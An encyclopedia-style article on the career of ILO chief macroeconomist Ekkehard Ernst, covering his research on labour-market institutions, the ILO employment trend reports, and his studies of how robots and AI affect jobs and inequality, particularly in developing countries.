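# Ekkehard Ernst: career and research on artificial intelligence and work at the International Labour Organization

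## Economics training and early posts at the OECD and the European Central Bank

Ekkehard Ernst is the chief macroeconomist of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. He joined the ILO in 2008, after posts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries that compares their economic policies, and at the European Central Bank (ECB) in Frankfurt. His task at the ILO is to work out where jobs and earnings are heading and how they could do better than current trends, according to his profile at Equitable Growth, a Washington research group. He is also responsible for flagship reports, the regular publications of the ILO's main findings and forecasts, according to his profile at bloxberg, a blockchain network for researchers.

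The ILO was founded in 1919, is based in Geneva and has 187 member states. Unlike other UN agencies, it has a "tripartite" structure in which employers and workers vote alongside governments. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the yearly conference, which adopts non-binding recommendations and conventions that bind the states that ratify them. Critics, including the political scientist Robert Cox, have argued that this arrangement serves organized workers in rich countries and leaves out farm workers, temporary staff and others without a union. A reader raised that objection with Ernst in January 2014, during a public question session on Reddit. Ernst replied that minimum wages usually cover only formal jobs but help other workers too by "raising the standard of comparison", an example that addresses who benefits but not who gets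 a vote.

### Studies and posts

Ernst studied in Mannheim and Saarbrücken in Germany, in Paris, and in the United States at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Santa Fe Institute, a centre in New Mexico for research on complex systems. He received his doctorate from the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales (EHESS) in Paris. The full list comes from EABCN's *Ekkehard Ernst*, an undated profile by the Euro Area Business Cycle Network, a forum for academic and central-bank economists. The Conference Board's *Ekkehard Ernst*, a profile from an American business research group, lists the same European cities and doctorate but not the American stays. Neither profile gives dates for his studies. In a later paper, Ernst thanks participants in a summer 2001 Santa Fe workshop, which shows he had contact with the institute then but not when he studied there.

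IDEAS's *Ekkehard Ernst*, a page built on the economics database RePEc, wrongly dates the doctorate to 2021, a year it takes from a genealogy of economists that users fill in themselves. An older EABCN profile, from Ernst's time at the ECB, already calls him Dr Ernst and lists the EHESS degree. Ernst said in 2014 that he started at the OECD after finishing the PhD, and his name is on OECD work from 2001, so he almost certainly earned the degree in 2001 or earlier. The 2021 date may be a typo for 2001, but that is a guess.

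*Labour Market Regulation, Industrial Relations, and Technological Regimes* (Bassanini and Ernst, December 2001) carries the usual disclaimer for OECD staff, that its views should not be attributed to the OECD Secretariat. That year Ernst also co-wrote an OECD study, *Product and Labour Markets Interactions in OECD Countries*, with Nicoletti, Bassanini and three others. He moved to the ECB's economics directorate in July 2002, according to the older EABCN profile, and was still there in June 2003, when he gave a paper at the Austrian central bank (OeNB). The proceedings, *The Transformation of the European Financial System* (OeNB, 2004), list his affiliation as the ECB.

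A revised version of that paper, Ernst (2005), in *Financial Systems, Industrial Relations, and Industry Specialisation*, is dated winter 2004–2005 and lists an OECD address in Paris. Ernst then wrote or co-wrote four OECD working papers, two in 2006 and two in 2008. He most likely returned to the OECD around the end of 2004 and stayed until he left for the ILO. This is an inference, since the short profiles list each employer once and don't mention a return. But it fits Ernst's account on Reddit, in which country research at the OECD led him to apply to the ILO and the ECB does not come up.

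### Institutional complementarity

Much of Ernst's early research concerns institutional complementarity, the idea that one institution, such as job protection, works better or worse depending on others, such as the financial system. He developed this idea with Bruno Amable and Stefano Palombarini at CEPREMAP, a Paris research centre, in a project funded by the French Ministry of Education and Research. Amable (2003) credits discussions with Ernst and Palombarini as a great stimulus for his book *The Diversity of Modern Capitalism*.

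Amable, Ernst and Palombarini (2005), in *How do financial markets affect industrial relations*, modelled wage bargaining between a firm and a trade union that can either cooperate for the firm's long-term success or fight over current income. To cooperate, the union may have to limit its wage demands now so that the firm is more likely to survive, and it will do so only if it expects to gain later. Whether it can expect this depends on the firm's investors. If they are patient, the firm can keep its side of the bargain, and both sides can end up better off than they would by fighting. If investors want immediate returns, a promise of future gains has little credibility, and each side takes what it can get. Even with patient investors, cooperation is at risk when either the firm or the union becomes too weak.

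Amable's book sets out the formal definitions from the project. Let F be a measure of how well an economy performs. Let x be its wage bargaining, centralized (x₁) or decentralized (x₂), and let y be its financial system, with strong banks (y₁) or weak ones (y₂). The two institutions are complements if

F(x₁, y₁) − F(x₂, y₁) ≥ F(x₁, y₂) − F(x₂, y₂).

This condition means that centralizing wage bargaining must add at least as much where banks are strong as where they are weak. Suppose that centralized bargaining with strong banks scores 2, decentralized bargaining with weak banks also scores 2, and either mixture scores 1. Centralizing then raises the score by 1 where banks are strong and lowers it by 1 where they are weak, so the condition holds. But it would also hold if decentralized bargaining with weak banks scored 0, and then only centralized bargaining with strong banks would be worth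 having. Comparing kinds of capitalism requires the stricter condition that both matched systems score higher than both mixtures, so that a country that changes only one institution does worse.

This is a reason not to combine the best parts of every country's system. Amable criticizes competitiveness rankings, which in the 1990s implied an ideal economy with Danish education, Swedish employment policy and American labour-market regulation. He doubts that anyone knows whether such a mixture would be viable. It is harder to say which matched system a country should want. In the 2005 article, cooperation under patient investors is better for both the firm and the union. But in an example from Amable's book, centralized bargaining with banks favours workers, decentralized bargaining with financial markets favours savers and investors, and the total is the same. Each result follows from the payoffs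 that the modellers chose, so theory alone will not settle the question.

### Testing the idea on industries and innovation

At the OECD, Ernst and Andrea Bassanini asked whether regulation holds back innovation. Their 2002 working paper, *Labour Market Institutions, Product Market Regulation, and Innovation*, uses regressions to relate innovation across OECD countries to their rules on labour and on competition between firms. More competition seemed to go with better innovation performance, provided that intellectual property stayed protected. Bassanini and Ernst (2006) kept this finding when they republished the study under the same title.

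The effect of job protection on innovation, by contrast, varied in direction and size with a country's system of industrial relations and with the industry, according to the 2002 abstract. The reasoning is that a firm bringing in a new technology needs new skills, which it can get by replacing its staff or by retraining and moving the people it has. A law that makes dismissals expensive costs a firm little if it can retrain and move staff (economists call this an internal labour market), but is a real burden if it cannot. Bassanini and Ernst claimed only "some cross-country evidence" for their results, which is about right because a comparison between countries cannot show what would happen to innovation in one country that changed its dismissal law.

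The paper that Ernst took to Vienna in 2003 tests complementarity head on. It covers the growth of 27 industries, most of them in manufacturing, in 19 OECD countries between 1970 and 1995. Ernst described each industry by its need for skilled labour, for bank loans and for equity, meaning money from shareholders. He measured these needs in countries where he expected supply to respond most readily, so that the figures would reflect what the industry wanted and not what it could get: Germany for skills, Japan for bank finance and the United States for equity. In simplified form, the regression is

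growth of industry i in country k = aᵢ + aₖ + b·xₖzᵢ + c·(x′ₖx″ₖ)zᵢ + error.

Here zᵢ is the industry's need, xₖ is a single institution of the country, and x′ₖ and x″ₖ are a pair of institutions, one financial and one labour-market. The terms aᵢ and aₖ account for whatever makes an industry grow fast in every country or a country grow fast in every industry. The main coefficient, c, is positive if the two institutions do more in combination for industries with that need.

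Ernst found several such combinations. Industries that relied on skills or bank loans grew faster where firms had a few large owners and unions or job protection were strong. Industries that relied on equity grew faster where firms had many small shareholders and labour relations were flexible. Strengthening one institution without the other did not help. This may explain why earlier studies, which examined labour-market institutions one at a time, had found so little. Ernst's own regressions on single institutions had similarly weak results, with only five of nine labour-market terms statistically significant. Unionization went with faster growth in equity-dependent industries, the opposite of what he had predicted.

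When Ernst used a method that gives less weight to outliers, the combined effects became weaker, though they remained significant at the 10 per cent level. He left out capital intensity and domestic demand because he saw no way to separate cause from effect for them in this kind of data. The 19 countries also had few distinct combinations of finance and labour law, which is another reason for caution. According to the OeNB editorial, Jürgen Janger, the commentator at the Vienna workshop, still thought the finding important because the complementarity school had until then offered little econometric evidence. He wanted to see the link from the growth of industries to the growth of whole economies.

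The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck was more sceptical of the concept itself. He argued at the same workshop that governments and firms rarely know enough to fit institutions together on purpose, and that the fit keeps shifting as conditions change. Höpner (2005) added that complementarity gives only weak predictions about how institutions will change. These objections count against using Ernst's growth patterns as a blueprint for reform, because a combination that suited the industries of 1970 to 1995 may not suit later ones. They do not refute the patterns themselves. Ernst kept working with the idea and discussed it alongside theories of economic growth in *La place des institutions dans la théorie de la croissance* (Ernst, 2007).

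### Employment that adjusts slowly

Ernst's main job at the ECB was to coordinate a project on which sectors EU countries specialize in and what shifts between sectors mean for business cycles, inflation and monetary policy. A large joint report of July 2004, whose abstract appears on the bank's author page, ECB's *Ekkehard Ernst*, covers the same subject. According to the report, production was more alike across EU countries than across the United States, and business cycles in the euro area had become more similar during the 1990s, which helps a central bank that sets one interest rate for all members. The report attributes Europe's lag in productivity growth since the mid-1990s to stronger American results in retail and wholesale trade, finance and high-tech manufacturing.

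Ernst returned to the subject of labour markets in *Quantifying the impact of structural reforms*, a working paper with Gong and other colleagues that the ECB published in August 2006, apparently after he had left the bank. They built a model in which wages are sticky and firms move only gradually towards the number of workers they want, and estimated it for 15 OECD countries. In a standard competitive model, wages and employment adjust at once when demand or technology changes. The estimates include a measure of each labour market's sluggishness, which compared well with the usual indicators of product and labour market regulation. This suggests that the model had captured something real about these countries.

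The four economists then treated sluggishness as something a government could change, and simulated how some of the countries would have fared with more flexible labour markets. Consumption would have fluctuated less relative to production, and resources would have been better spread over time, but workers would have faced a higher risk of losing their jobs. The case for deregulation therefore depends on who bears that risk and what insurance they have. The simulation also varies only labour-market flexibility, not the financial system. This fits poorly with Ernst's other work of the period, in which the effect of flexible labour relations depended on who owned the firms.

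Ernst's later OECD papers were closer to day-to-day policy. EconPapers' *Details about Ekkehard Ernst* lists 2006 studies of innovation in the Netherlands and schooling in Luxembourg. It also lists two studies from 2008, one on the Dutch tax and benefit system and another on labour shortages and how to bring people outside the labour market back into it. By his own account, this sort of country research on labour markets drew him to the ILO, where he applied for a position through the website.

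## Work on the ILO's global employment reports

Ernst joined the ILO in 2008, the year the global financial crisis broke out. By 2010 he worked at the International Institute for Labour Studies, a research centre that the ILO had set up in 1960 and that published a yearly *World of Work Report*. *World of work report 2010* (Torres, Tobin and colleagues, 2010) lists Ernst as the sole author of a chapter on financial reform and as co-author, with Matthieu Charpe and Uma Rani, of a chapter on fiscal policy.

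Governments had spent heavily to stop the recession and were now cutting back. Raymond Torres, the institute's director, argued in his editorial against cutting too bluntly. He wrote that training, job-search help and work-sharing schemes cost little and keep people in the labour market, where they later pay taxes. Public deficits could therefore end up lower than under badly designed austerity. The institute now expected employment in advanced economies to return to its pre-crisis level by 2015, two years later than it had forecast in 2009.

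The chapter on finance covers banks, which governments had rescued without demanding deep reforms. This gave banks reason to take risks and count on another rescue, a problem economists call moral hazard. Banks were also lending less, and small firms rely on bank loans to invest and hire. One proposed remedy was a tax on financial activities. The financial industry objected that reform would make loans more expensive during the transition. Torres replied that the long-term benefits were clearly more important, although his editorial gives no figures for the costs or the benefits.

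Ernst had a much smaller part in the next edition, *World of Work Report 2011*, in which Torres, Curci and colleagues (2011) credit him only with contributions to an earlier draft of the first chapter, on employment and social unrest. By then the institute had pushed back its forecast of a recovery in advanced economies by another year, to 2016. The report also includes other researchers' finding that the share of profits in national income rose in more than 83 per cent of countries between 2000 and 2009, but that firms increasingly used those profits to pay dividends instead of investing. This finding became central to Ernst's public argument in 2014.

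### Counting the world's unemployed

Ernst's role was larger in the ILO's *Global Employment Trends 2014*, published on 21 January 2014 (IISD, 2014). He headed the Employment Trends Unit, which prepared the report, and coordinated the work with Christian Viegelahn and Steven Kapsos. The EconPapers catalogue lists Ernst, Viegelahn and Kapsos (2014) as the authors, but the acknowledgements name 18 writers. Ernst co-wrote the executive summary, the sections on advanced economies and on the Middle East and North Africa, and the chapter on policy. Valia Bourmpoula prepared the global estimates.

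The best-known of these estimates is that almost 202 million people were unemployed in 2013, about 5 million more than in 2012. Because nobody can count the world's unemployed directly, the ILO starts from national unemployment rates, which come mostly from household surveys and can arrive a year or more late. Its models estimate how unemployment moves with economic growth and use growth figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to fill gaps and make forecasts. The ILO then multiplies each country's unemployment rate by its estimated labour force to get the number of unemployed people. For 52 countries, the 2013 rate used data from only some quarters of the year.

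The report includes a comparison of two runs of the models, from July and October 2013, which gives an idea of how firm the numbers are:

| | 2012 (millions) | 2013 (millions) | Increase (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 run | 196.3 | 202.2 | 5.9 |
| October 2013 run | 196.9 | 201.8 | 4.9 |

The total for 2013 hardly changed from 202 million, but the increase, reported in headlines as "5 million more", shrank by a million in three months. Two revisions had opposite effects on the count. New data on growth and unemployment raised the estimated unemployment rate by 0.04 percentage points for 2012 and by 0.01 points for 2013. New labour force data, including an Indian household survey, cut the estimated world labour force by 12.4 million, which lowered the number of unemployed people at any given rate.

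The ILO forecast that unemployment would pass 215 million by 2018 if the IMF's growth projections were right. The unemployment rate would stay at about 6 per cent, but the labour force would grow by 42.6 million people a year and the number of jobs by only about 40 million. If growth were about a percentage point lower each year, another 5 million people would be unemployed. The ILO warned that growth forecasts had been too optimistic for two years running. Its own unemployment forecast looks too pessimistic in the longer run, since it later estimated 186 million unemployed for 2024, although revisions to national data may explain part of the difference.

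The unemployment count also leaves out people who have given up looking for work. The ILO put their number at 23 million and included them in a "jobs gap" of 62 million, the difference between actual employment and the level it would have reached on the pre-crisis trend. In his Reddit session that January, Ernst said that unemployment in the United States was falling partly because discouraged people had stopped searching, so the rate made the recovery look better than it was.

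### Profits, stimulus and minimum wages

Ernst opened the Reddit session by claiming that rising profits and booming stock markets were not creating jobs. The executive summary he co-wrote gives the reasoning. Wages had grown more slowly than productivity and governments were cutting spending, so firms saw too few customers to justify expanding. Central banks had made borrowing very cheap, but with demand weak and the future uncertain, large firms tended to buy back their own shares and raise dividends. More and more of the new money went into shares and housing, which risked another bubble.

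On this account, buybacks are mostly a symptom of weak demand. A firm that expects no new customers will not hire just because it can no longer buy its own shares, and shareholders who receive the money can spend it or invest it elsewhere. Ernst sometimes put the point more strongly, telling one reader that the wealth gap came from profits being used as "casino money in the financial markets". But most of his advice was about demand, which fits the reasoning in the summary better.

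Ernst said it was "definitely too early" for the US central bank to wind down its bond purchases, and that he would wait until employment was climbing again. He estimated that US unemployment would have been one to two percentage points higher without such measures. He also wanted governments to spend more on infrastructure such as roads and bridges, and to coordinate their spending to reduce businesses' uncertainty about the future. When asked about Britain's return to growth, he agreed with the economist Paul Krugman that it did not vindicate austerity. He said that every country gets out of a crisis eventually, and that what matters is the cost. Greece expected to start growing again that year, after six years of contraction.

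In a simulation in the policy chapter, higher labour incomes and less austerity lowered unemployment in the high-income members of the G20, a group of large economies, by 1.8 percentage points by 2020, equal to 6.1 million jobs. Another estimate in the chapter is that doubling spending, from about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of national income, on active labour market policies such as training and help with job search would create 3.9 million jobs in advanced economies. Both results depend on the models' assumptions about how strongly employment responds to spending.

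Ernst was less interested in deregulation as a cure, at least for Spain. He pointed out that Spain's labour rules had changed little since the crisis began, yet unemployment before the crisis had been less than half as high. He said Spain lacked jobs to replace those lost in construction. This is a good argument against blaming the rules for the whole increase, but rules that do little harm in a boom may still slow a recovery. He did recommend removing certain regulations in South Africa. In another answer, he gave a popular version of his early research on institutions, saying that America would do well in technology start-ups and Europe in industries such as car-making that need experienced workers with strong protections.

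A reader then raised the standard economic objection that a minimum wage above the market level makes firms hire fewer people and buy more machines. Ernst answered that this holds only at full employment. He said that companies in many sectors have enough power to keep wages down, so a higher minimum would raise low incomes and total spending without destroying jobs.

Of the three claims in this answer, the one about companies' power is the strongest. A firm with few competitors for its workers may leave posts empty, because attracting one more person would mean raising pay for everyone. A minimum wage removes that reason, so up to a point it can raise both pay and employment. The claim about full employment is weaker. If a worker produces less than the new minimum, the firm has a reason to cut the job, however many other people are looking for work. The claim about spending holds only if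 low-paid workers spend more of the extra money than the owners or customers who pay for it would have. Ernst himself acknowledged that no single minimum wage suits every country and that wage demands have to stay in line with productivity.

The same reader suggested cash payments to all citizens as an alternative. Ernst objected that employers would then cut wages and leave the state to make up the difference. He was more favorable toward a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings, as long as people did not lose a dollar of support for every dollar they earned. Several other readers asked about automation, which he later researched.

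### World Employment and Social Outlook: Trends

The ILO's yearly forecasts later moved to a new series, *World Employment and Social Outlook: Trends*. Ernst is "responsible" for it, according to his profiles at SDGs Who's Who, a directory of people working on the UN's development goals, and at bloxberg. The acknowledgements in the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2023) and in the editions of 2024 and 2025 are more exact:

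| Edition | Who coordinated and led it | Who wrote or prepared it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Stefan Kühn, with Ernst supervising the process | Daniel Samaan, Ekkehard Ernst, Miguel Sanchez Martinez, Richard Horne, Stefan Kühn |
| 2024 | Ekkehard Ernst | Steven Tobin, Richard Horne, Lisa Feist, Miguel Sanchez Martinez, Pascal Kampert |
| 2025 | Ekkehard Ernst | Ten colleagues, including Stefan Kühn, Richard Horne and Matthieu Charpe |

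Ernst can thus fairly be called "responsible" for the 2024 and 2025 reports, if that means leading the team and not writing the text. In 2023 he headed the unit and co-wrote the report, but Kühn led the work on it. Richard Samans, then director of the ILO's research department, had overall charge of all three. Ernst's unit shares the estimates with a unit in the statistics department under Kapsos, his co-coordinator from 2014. The ILO's bureaus for employers and for workers commented on the 2023 and 2024 editions before publication.

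The ILO shortened the report's title to *Employment and Social Trends* for the 2026 edition, published in January. Caroline Fredrickson, head of the research department, presented it to reporters, according to the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune (2026). Ernst's role in that edition is unconfirmed.

The problem these reports describe has changed since 2014. Unemployment is low, but many jobs are of poor quality. The ILO estimated a world unemployment rate of 5.1 per cent for 2023, yet real wages fell that year in most G20 countries because pay did not keep up with prices. It expects a rate of 4.9 per cent for 2026, according to the UN news article *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026). About 284 million workers still live on less than three dollars a day, according to the foreword of *Employment and Social Trends 2026* (ILO, 2026). The 2023 edition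 has a lower figure, 214 million, but it uses a poverty line of $1.90 a day, so the two figures do not show that poverty has risen.

Comparing unemployment rates from different editions also requires care. The 2023 edition gives a rate of 5.8 per cent for 2022. A year later, the ILO called the 2023 rate of 5.1 per cent a "modest improvement", which suggests that it had since revised the 2022 figure down.

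The 2023 edition also introduced a new measure of the jobs gap, which counts everyone who wants a job and does not have one. In 2022 this came to 473 million people, of whom 205 million counted as unemployed. The others had given up searching or could not start at short notice, often because they were caring for relatives. Women and men had similar unemployment rates, but the jobs gap was 15.0 per cent for women and 10.5 per cent for men. By 2024 the total had fallen to about 402 million, including 186 million unemployed.

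Slow productivity growth is a concern in all of these editions. The 2023 report has a chapter on whether the digital economy could revive it. In 2024 the ILO found that productivity growth had quickly returned to its low pre-pandemic pace, even though digital technology seemed to be advancing faster. The team Ernst led in 2025 added that growth had weakened within industry and modern services despite a decade of heavy investment in robots. In the 2026 edition, the ILO noted that the expected benefits of AI had yet to appear in economy-wide productivity figures.

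### Titles, research on finance, and Geneva Macro Labs

Ernst was head of the Employment Trends Unit in January 2014 and head of the Macroeconomic Policies and Jobs Unit in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. In between, he probably headed the Job-friendly Macroeconomic Policy unit, a title that appears in his undated EABCN profile. The same profile calls him chief macroeconomist, so he seems to have used that title while running a unit. Some press reports call him "chief economist" instead, and a photo caption at bloxberg calls him "ILO Chief of Research", a title that doesn't match any post in the ILO's own reports. Samans and then Fredrickson headed the research department. According to the Conference Board, Ernst also runs a yearly summer academy on forecasting tools with the ILO's training centre in Turin.

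Alongside the reports, Ernst has published research on finance and unemployment, including work on financial frictions, the obstacles that keep money from reaching firms that could use it. A firm that cannot get a loan may put off hiring even when it has customers, so trouble in banking can raise unemployment. His 2010 chapter examines how stricter financial regulation affects job creation in G20 countries. This research continues his earlier interest in how investors affect employment. In his 2005 article with Amable and Palombarini, patient investors made it easier for firms and unions to cooperate, while the later work concerns whether firms can get money at all. In July 2011 he became a policy fellow of IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn.

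In 2017 Ernst co-founded Geneva Macro Labs, a think tank that brings researchers and practitioners together to work on global challenges and the UN's development goals. He is its president, according to his speaker page at Building Bridges, a sustainable finance conference in Geneva. His profile at the Euro-Mediterranean Economists Association also lists "existential risks" among the think tank's subjects. He has also worked on ways to put a value on natural resources, especially in the oceans, to help pay for a "just transition", meaning a move to a greener economy that does not leave workers to bear the cost. The profiles do not report any results of this work.

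## How Ernst came to study robots and artificial intelligence

In the January 2014 Reddit session, several readers asked Ernst whether machines were taking people's jobs. One expected self-driving vehicles to put taxi drivers, truck drivers and airline pilots out of work. Ernst agreed that technology would keep displacing jobs, citing the Paris metro, where more and more trains ran without a driver. He said that people who lose such jobs can find others with the right training, such as maintaining the driverless systems. He conceded that there might be fewer of these new jobs than jobs lost. But he argued that technicians earn and spend more, which creates work elsewhere, provided that the profits from the technology spread through the economy and don't stay in the financial markets.

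Another reader thought that mechanization was eliminating jobs faster than policy could respond. Ernst answered that mechanization was nothing new and that job losses in industry had largely levelled off. The problem, he said, was that no new jobs were appearing in other areas. He also told a reader who worried about low-skilled work that medium-skilled jobs were at the highest risk, while high- and low-skilled jobs were growing.

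On 29 January, Ernst returned to the question on his blog. He thought many economists dismissed it too easily by assuming an ideal world in which anyone who loses a job today finds one in a different sector tomorrow. He believed that technology changes which jobs exist but does not necessarily reduce their number. He cited the American economist Tyler Cowen's example that it takes about 300 people to keep an unmanned drone in the air for 24 hours, but only about 100 for the F-16 fighter it replaces. He added that productivity growth in advanced economies was barely half what it had been in the 1990s, and that fewer workers than before were moving straight from a job into unemployment. He concluded that there was enough work to do, but that workers often lacked the skills for it.

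The point about productivity is the best of these. If machines were replacing people at record speed, output per worker should have been rising fast, and it was not. The drone is a poor example, because a machine that needs three times as many people saves no labour and so is weak evidence about machines that do. The conclusion about skills also fits badly with what Ernst had said on Reddit days earlier. Training helps people fill vacancies, but it helps much less if the economy is not creating any.

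Ernst's studies of robots and AI began to appear in 2018. The stated reason for them is that economists knew little about robots in emerging economies and had almost no data on AI. The studies don't include Ernst's own reasons for taking up the subject, so a link to the questions of 2014 is a guess.

### The forecast that half of jobs were at risk

Much of the debate in those years was about a forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of computerization. They asked experts in machine learning whether computer-controlled equipment could do a job's tasks if enough data were available, according to the summary in *The interaction effects of automation and population aging on labor market*. They combined the answers with O*NET, an American database that describes what people do in each occupation, and estimated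 the probability of computerization for each of 702 occupations. Other researchers estimated about one third for Finland and Norway. The World Bank's estimates for developing countries were higher, at 69 per cent for India, 77 per cent for China and 85 per cent for Ethiopia.

In *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ernst, Rossana Merola and Daniel Samaan objected that all such studies estimate how many jobs machines could destroy but leave out the jobs that new technology creates, so the studies cannot show whether employment will rise or fall. Merola and Samaan were Ernst's colleagues in the ILO's research department, which had published a first version of the paper in 2018.

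The three economists used a task-based approach, treating a job as a bundle of tasks and asking which of them machines can do. An airline pilot flies the plane by hand for only about seven minutes of an average flight, yet airlines still want a human in the cockpit for emergencies. Cash machines took over much of a bank clerk's work from the 1970s, but they also made branches cheaper to open, so American banks opened more branches. Employment in banking grew, and clerks moved into sales and advice. If customers had not wanted more branches, the machines would have reduced the number of jobs.

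### Robots and jobs in 41 countries

In *Robots worldwide* (2018), Francesco Carbonero, Ernst and Enzo Weber measured how robots had already affected employment. Carbonero and Weber worked at the IAB, the research institute of Germany's federal employment agency. Earlier studies covered mostly rich countries and had conflicting results. One found that robots had reduced employment in the United States, while another found that new service jobs in Germany had made up for the losses in manufacturing.

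The data on robots come from the International Federation of Robotics, which counts industrial robots by country, industry and use. Carbonero and colleagues combined these counts with figures on employment, wages and output. The combined data covered 41 countries and 15 sectors from 2005 to 2014. About 85 per cent of the robots were in manufacturing, especially the car industry.

A simple comparison of robots and jobs would be misleading. In a boom, firms hire people and buy robots at the same time. And where workers are plentiful, firms have less reason to buy robots in the first place. To deal with booms, the three economists compared long-run trends and not yearly changes. In simplified form, their regression is

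trend in employment = a·(trend in robots) + b·(trend in output) + c·(trend in wages) + industry effect + error.

All four trends are in logarithms, so a is roughly the percentage change in employment that goes with 1 per cent more robots.

To deal with the supply of workers, they needed an "instrument", something that leads firms to use more robots but has no other effect on employment. They chose the versatility of robots. In 1993 most robots did a few tasks such as welding and assembly, and over the next two decades they spread to others such as packaging. Each country's versatility index is one divided by the standard deviation of the shares of its robots in each task. If there were only two tasks, a 90 to 10 split would give a standard deviation of 0.4 and an index of 2.5, while a 60 to 40 split would give a standard deviation of 0.1 and an index of 10. The regression uses only the part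 of the growth in robots that goes with a rising index.

Carbonero, Ernst and Weber (2020), in *Robots Worldwide*, revised the estimates:

| Estimated effect on employment, 2005–2014 | 2018 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| World | −1.3% | −5% |
| Developed countries | −0.54% | −0.43% |
| Emerging countries | about −14% | about −11% |
| Emerging countries, from robots in developed countries | −5% | −5.5% |

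The new world figure, for example, comes from a coefficient of −0.209 and a 24 per cent increase in robots. The 11 per cent figure leaves out China, because including it gave a larger but much less certain estimate. The last row concerns "reshoring", when firms in rich countries use robots to make at home what they used to buy abroad. The introduction to the 2020 version gives this effect as −8 per cent, but the paper's own calculation gives −5.5 per cent.

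The losses apply to the industries that use robots. In emerging countries, greater robot use in manufacturing was also associated with more jobs outside manufacturing, so the 11 per cent loss is not a net loss for the whole economy. Carbonero and colleagues found no such gain in developed countries.

The small effect in rich countries is fairly credible. An American study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that each robot reduced employment by 5.6 workers, which implies a loss of about half a per cent. The figure for emerging countries, a loss of 11 per cent, is much harder to believe. India had 11,760 robots in 2014 and about 315 million workers. Even if the industries in the study employed only a tenth of those workers, an 11 per cent loss would mean nearly 300 jobs lost for every robot in the country.

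The large estimate may be a result of the instrument, since without it the estimated loss in emerging countries is only 2 per cent. Carbonero and colleagues argue that the simpler method understates the damage, which is possible. But a country where robots spread to new tasks is probably modernizing in other ways too, and because the index has a single trend for each country, it is hard for the regression to separate the effect of robots from that of other changes. The estimate for emerging countries also rests on just 103 combinations of country and industry. The study gives reasonable grounds to think that automation can hurt poorer countries more than rich ones, but its estimate of the size of the loss is too uncertain to rely on.

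### Cheap capital and low-skilled workers

Ernst, Merola and Samaan were more hopeful about AI, which they described as the ability of machines to make predictions from large amounts of data and act on them in complex situations. AI takes over mental tasks, while robots take over physical ones. The economists argued that this difference could matter a great deal for poor countries.

They start with the price of equipment. An iPhone 7 cost about 220 dollars to make, but in the 1980s its memory alone would have cost around 1.2 million dollars in today's money. Factories have to buy and install robots, but many AI systems run on phones that people already have, and once a company has developed such a system, it can serve one more user at almost no cost. This matters most where credit is scarce. A farmer who can't borrow to buy a tractor may still get advice by phone on what to plant and when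 to water it. More than a third of the world's workers were in farming at the time, so better harvests could raise many people's incomes.

Cheap equipment would do little for low-skilled workers if only experts could use it. Since the 1970s, computers and robots had mostly replaced less educated workers and raised the demand for educated ones to run the machines. But Ernst and colleagues pointed out that in the 19th century, when unskilled labour was plentiful, firms developed machines that used it. Many AI systems are meant to give expert knowledge to people who don't have it, so AI could make low-skilled workers more productive. It could also do some of the work of well-paid professionals, such as reading X-rays and legal documents. Both effects could narrow the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

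They did not expect this to happen everywhere. Some AI systems, such as ride-hailing apps, replace the people who used to match customers with suppliers. Others sort images or documents, which leaves workers free for harder cases. A third kind manages electricity grids or supply chains that are too complex for people to manage well, and so adds work that nobody was doing. The effect on employment depends on the mix of these systems, which governments can influence through taxes and research funding. It also depends on whether customers buy much more when prices fall, as with the bank branches.

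The argument was careful but had little evidence behind it. Its examples included a Tunisian irrigation start-up and a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that online job matching could create 72 million jobs. Neither showed that AI had raised the pay of low-skilled workers. The three economists noted that the benefits and costs of AI had not yet appeared on a large scale.

### Market concentration and how to share the gains

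Low costs can also make a few companies very rich. A firm that has paid to develop an AI system can supply the whole market cheaply, leaving little for later competitors. More users also bring more data, which improves the system and attracts still more users. Ernst and colleagues expected such "superstar" firms to earn high profits and pay out a smaller share of their income in wages. Poor countries could lose out because rich ones would have the patents and most of the taxable profits.

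AI could also widen pay gaps inside firms. Software that predicts how little each applicant will accept lets an employer offer different pay for the same work. Women and ethnic minorities may accept less because employers have discriminated against them before, and a system that learns from past pay would perpetuate that discrimination. For these reasons, Ernst, Merola and Samaan saw inequality as a greater risk than job losses.

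In 2014 Ernst had called skills the main obstacle. The 2019 paper treats training as necessary but not enough, and proposes three ways to share the gains:

- **Profit sharing.** Workers would receive part of their company's profits, either individually or through collective funds. France already had such a scheme. Consumers could also get a share when a company makes a profitable product from their data.
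- **Taxes on digital capital.** Governments would tax the unusually high profits of digital companies, and could do so in the countries where the customers live. They could also make capital more expensive relative to labour, for example by ending tax deductions for interest. Ernst and colleagues discussed a tax on robots but thought a carbon tax more promising, because it encourages firms to save resources and not labour.
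- **Shorter working time.** Workers would take part of the gains as free time, possibly with a basic income. The three economists admitted that this would be hard to defend in rich countries whose workforce was growing slowly or shrinking.

A superstar firm may have very few employees, so sharing its profits with them would help a small group that probably earns well already. The paper does not address this problem, which a collective fund for all workers would avoid. Shorter hours share the gains only if hourly pay rises, since otherwise people work less and earn less. Taxing capital works against the hope that AI will make capital cheap. A tax on excess profits is better in this respect because it does not fall on the farmer's phone and software.

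The paper also recommends stronger competition law, public investment in digital networks and free access to basic AI tools. It cites OpenAI as an example of tech leaders sharing their expertise on a non-profit basis, though OpenAI has since become one of the largest commercial AI companies.

### AI exposure in Laos and Viet Nam

Measures of AI exposure estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could perform or change. Most of them describe American jobs, so they can be inaccurate for other countries. For example, a farmer in a poor country may spend more of the day in the field and less on accounts than an American farmer.

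Carbonero, Jeremy Davies, Ernst, Frank Fossen, Samaan and Alina Sorgner proposed a way round this problem in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Markets in Developing Countries* (2021). They started from American scores for 2,069 detailed work activities, such as those that make up a farmer's or a cashier's job. For each activity, seven to ten people had answered 23 questions about whether machine learning could do it.

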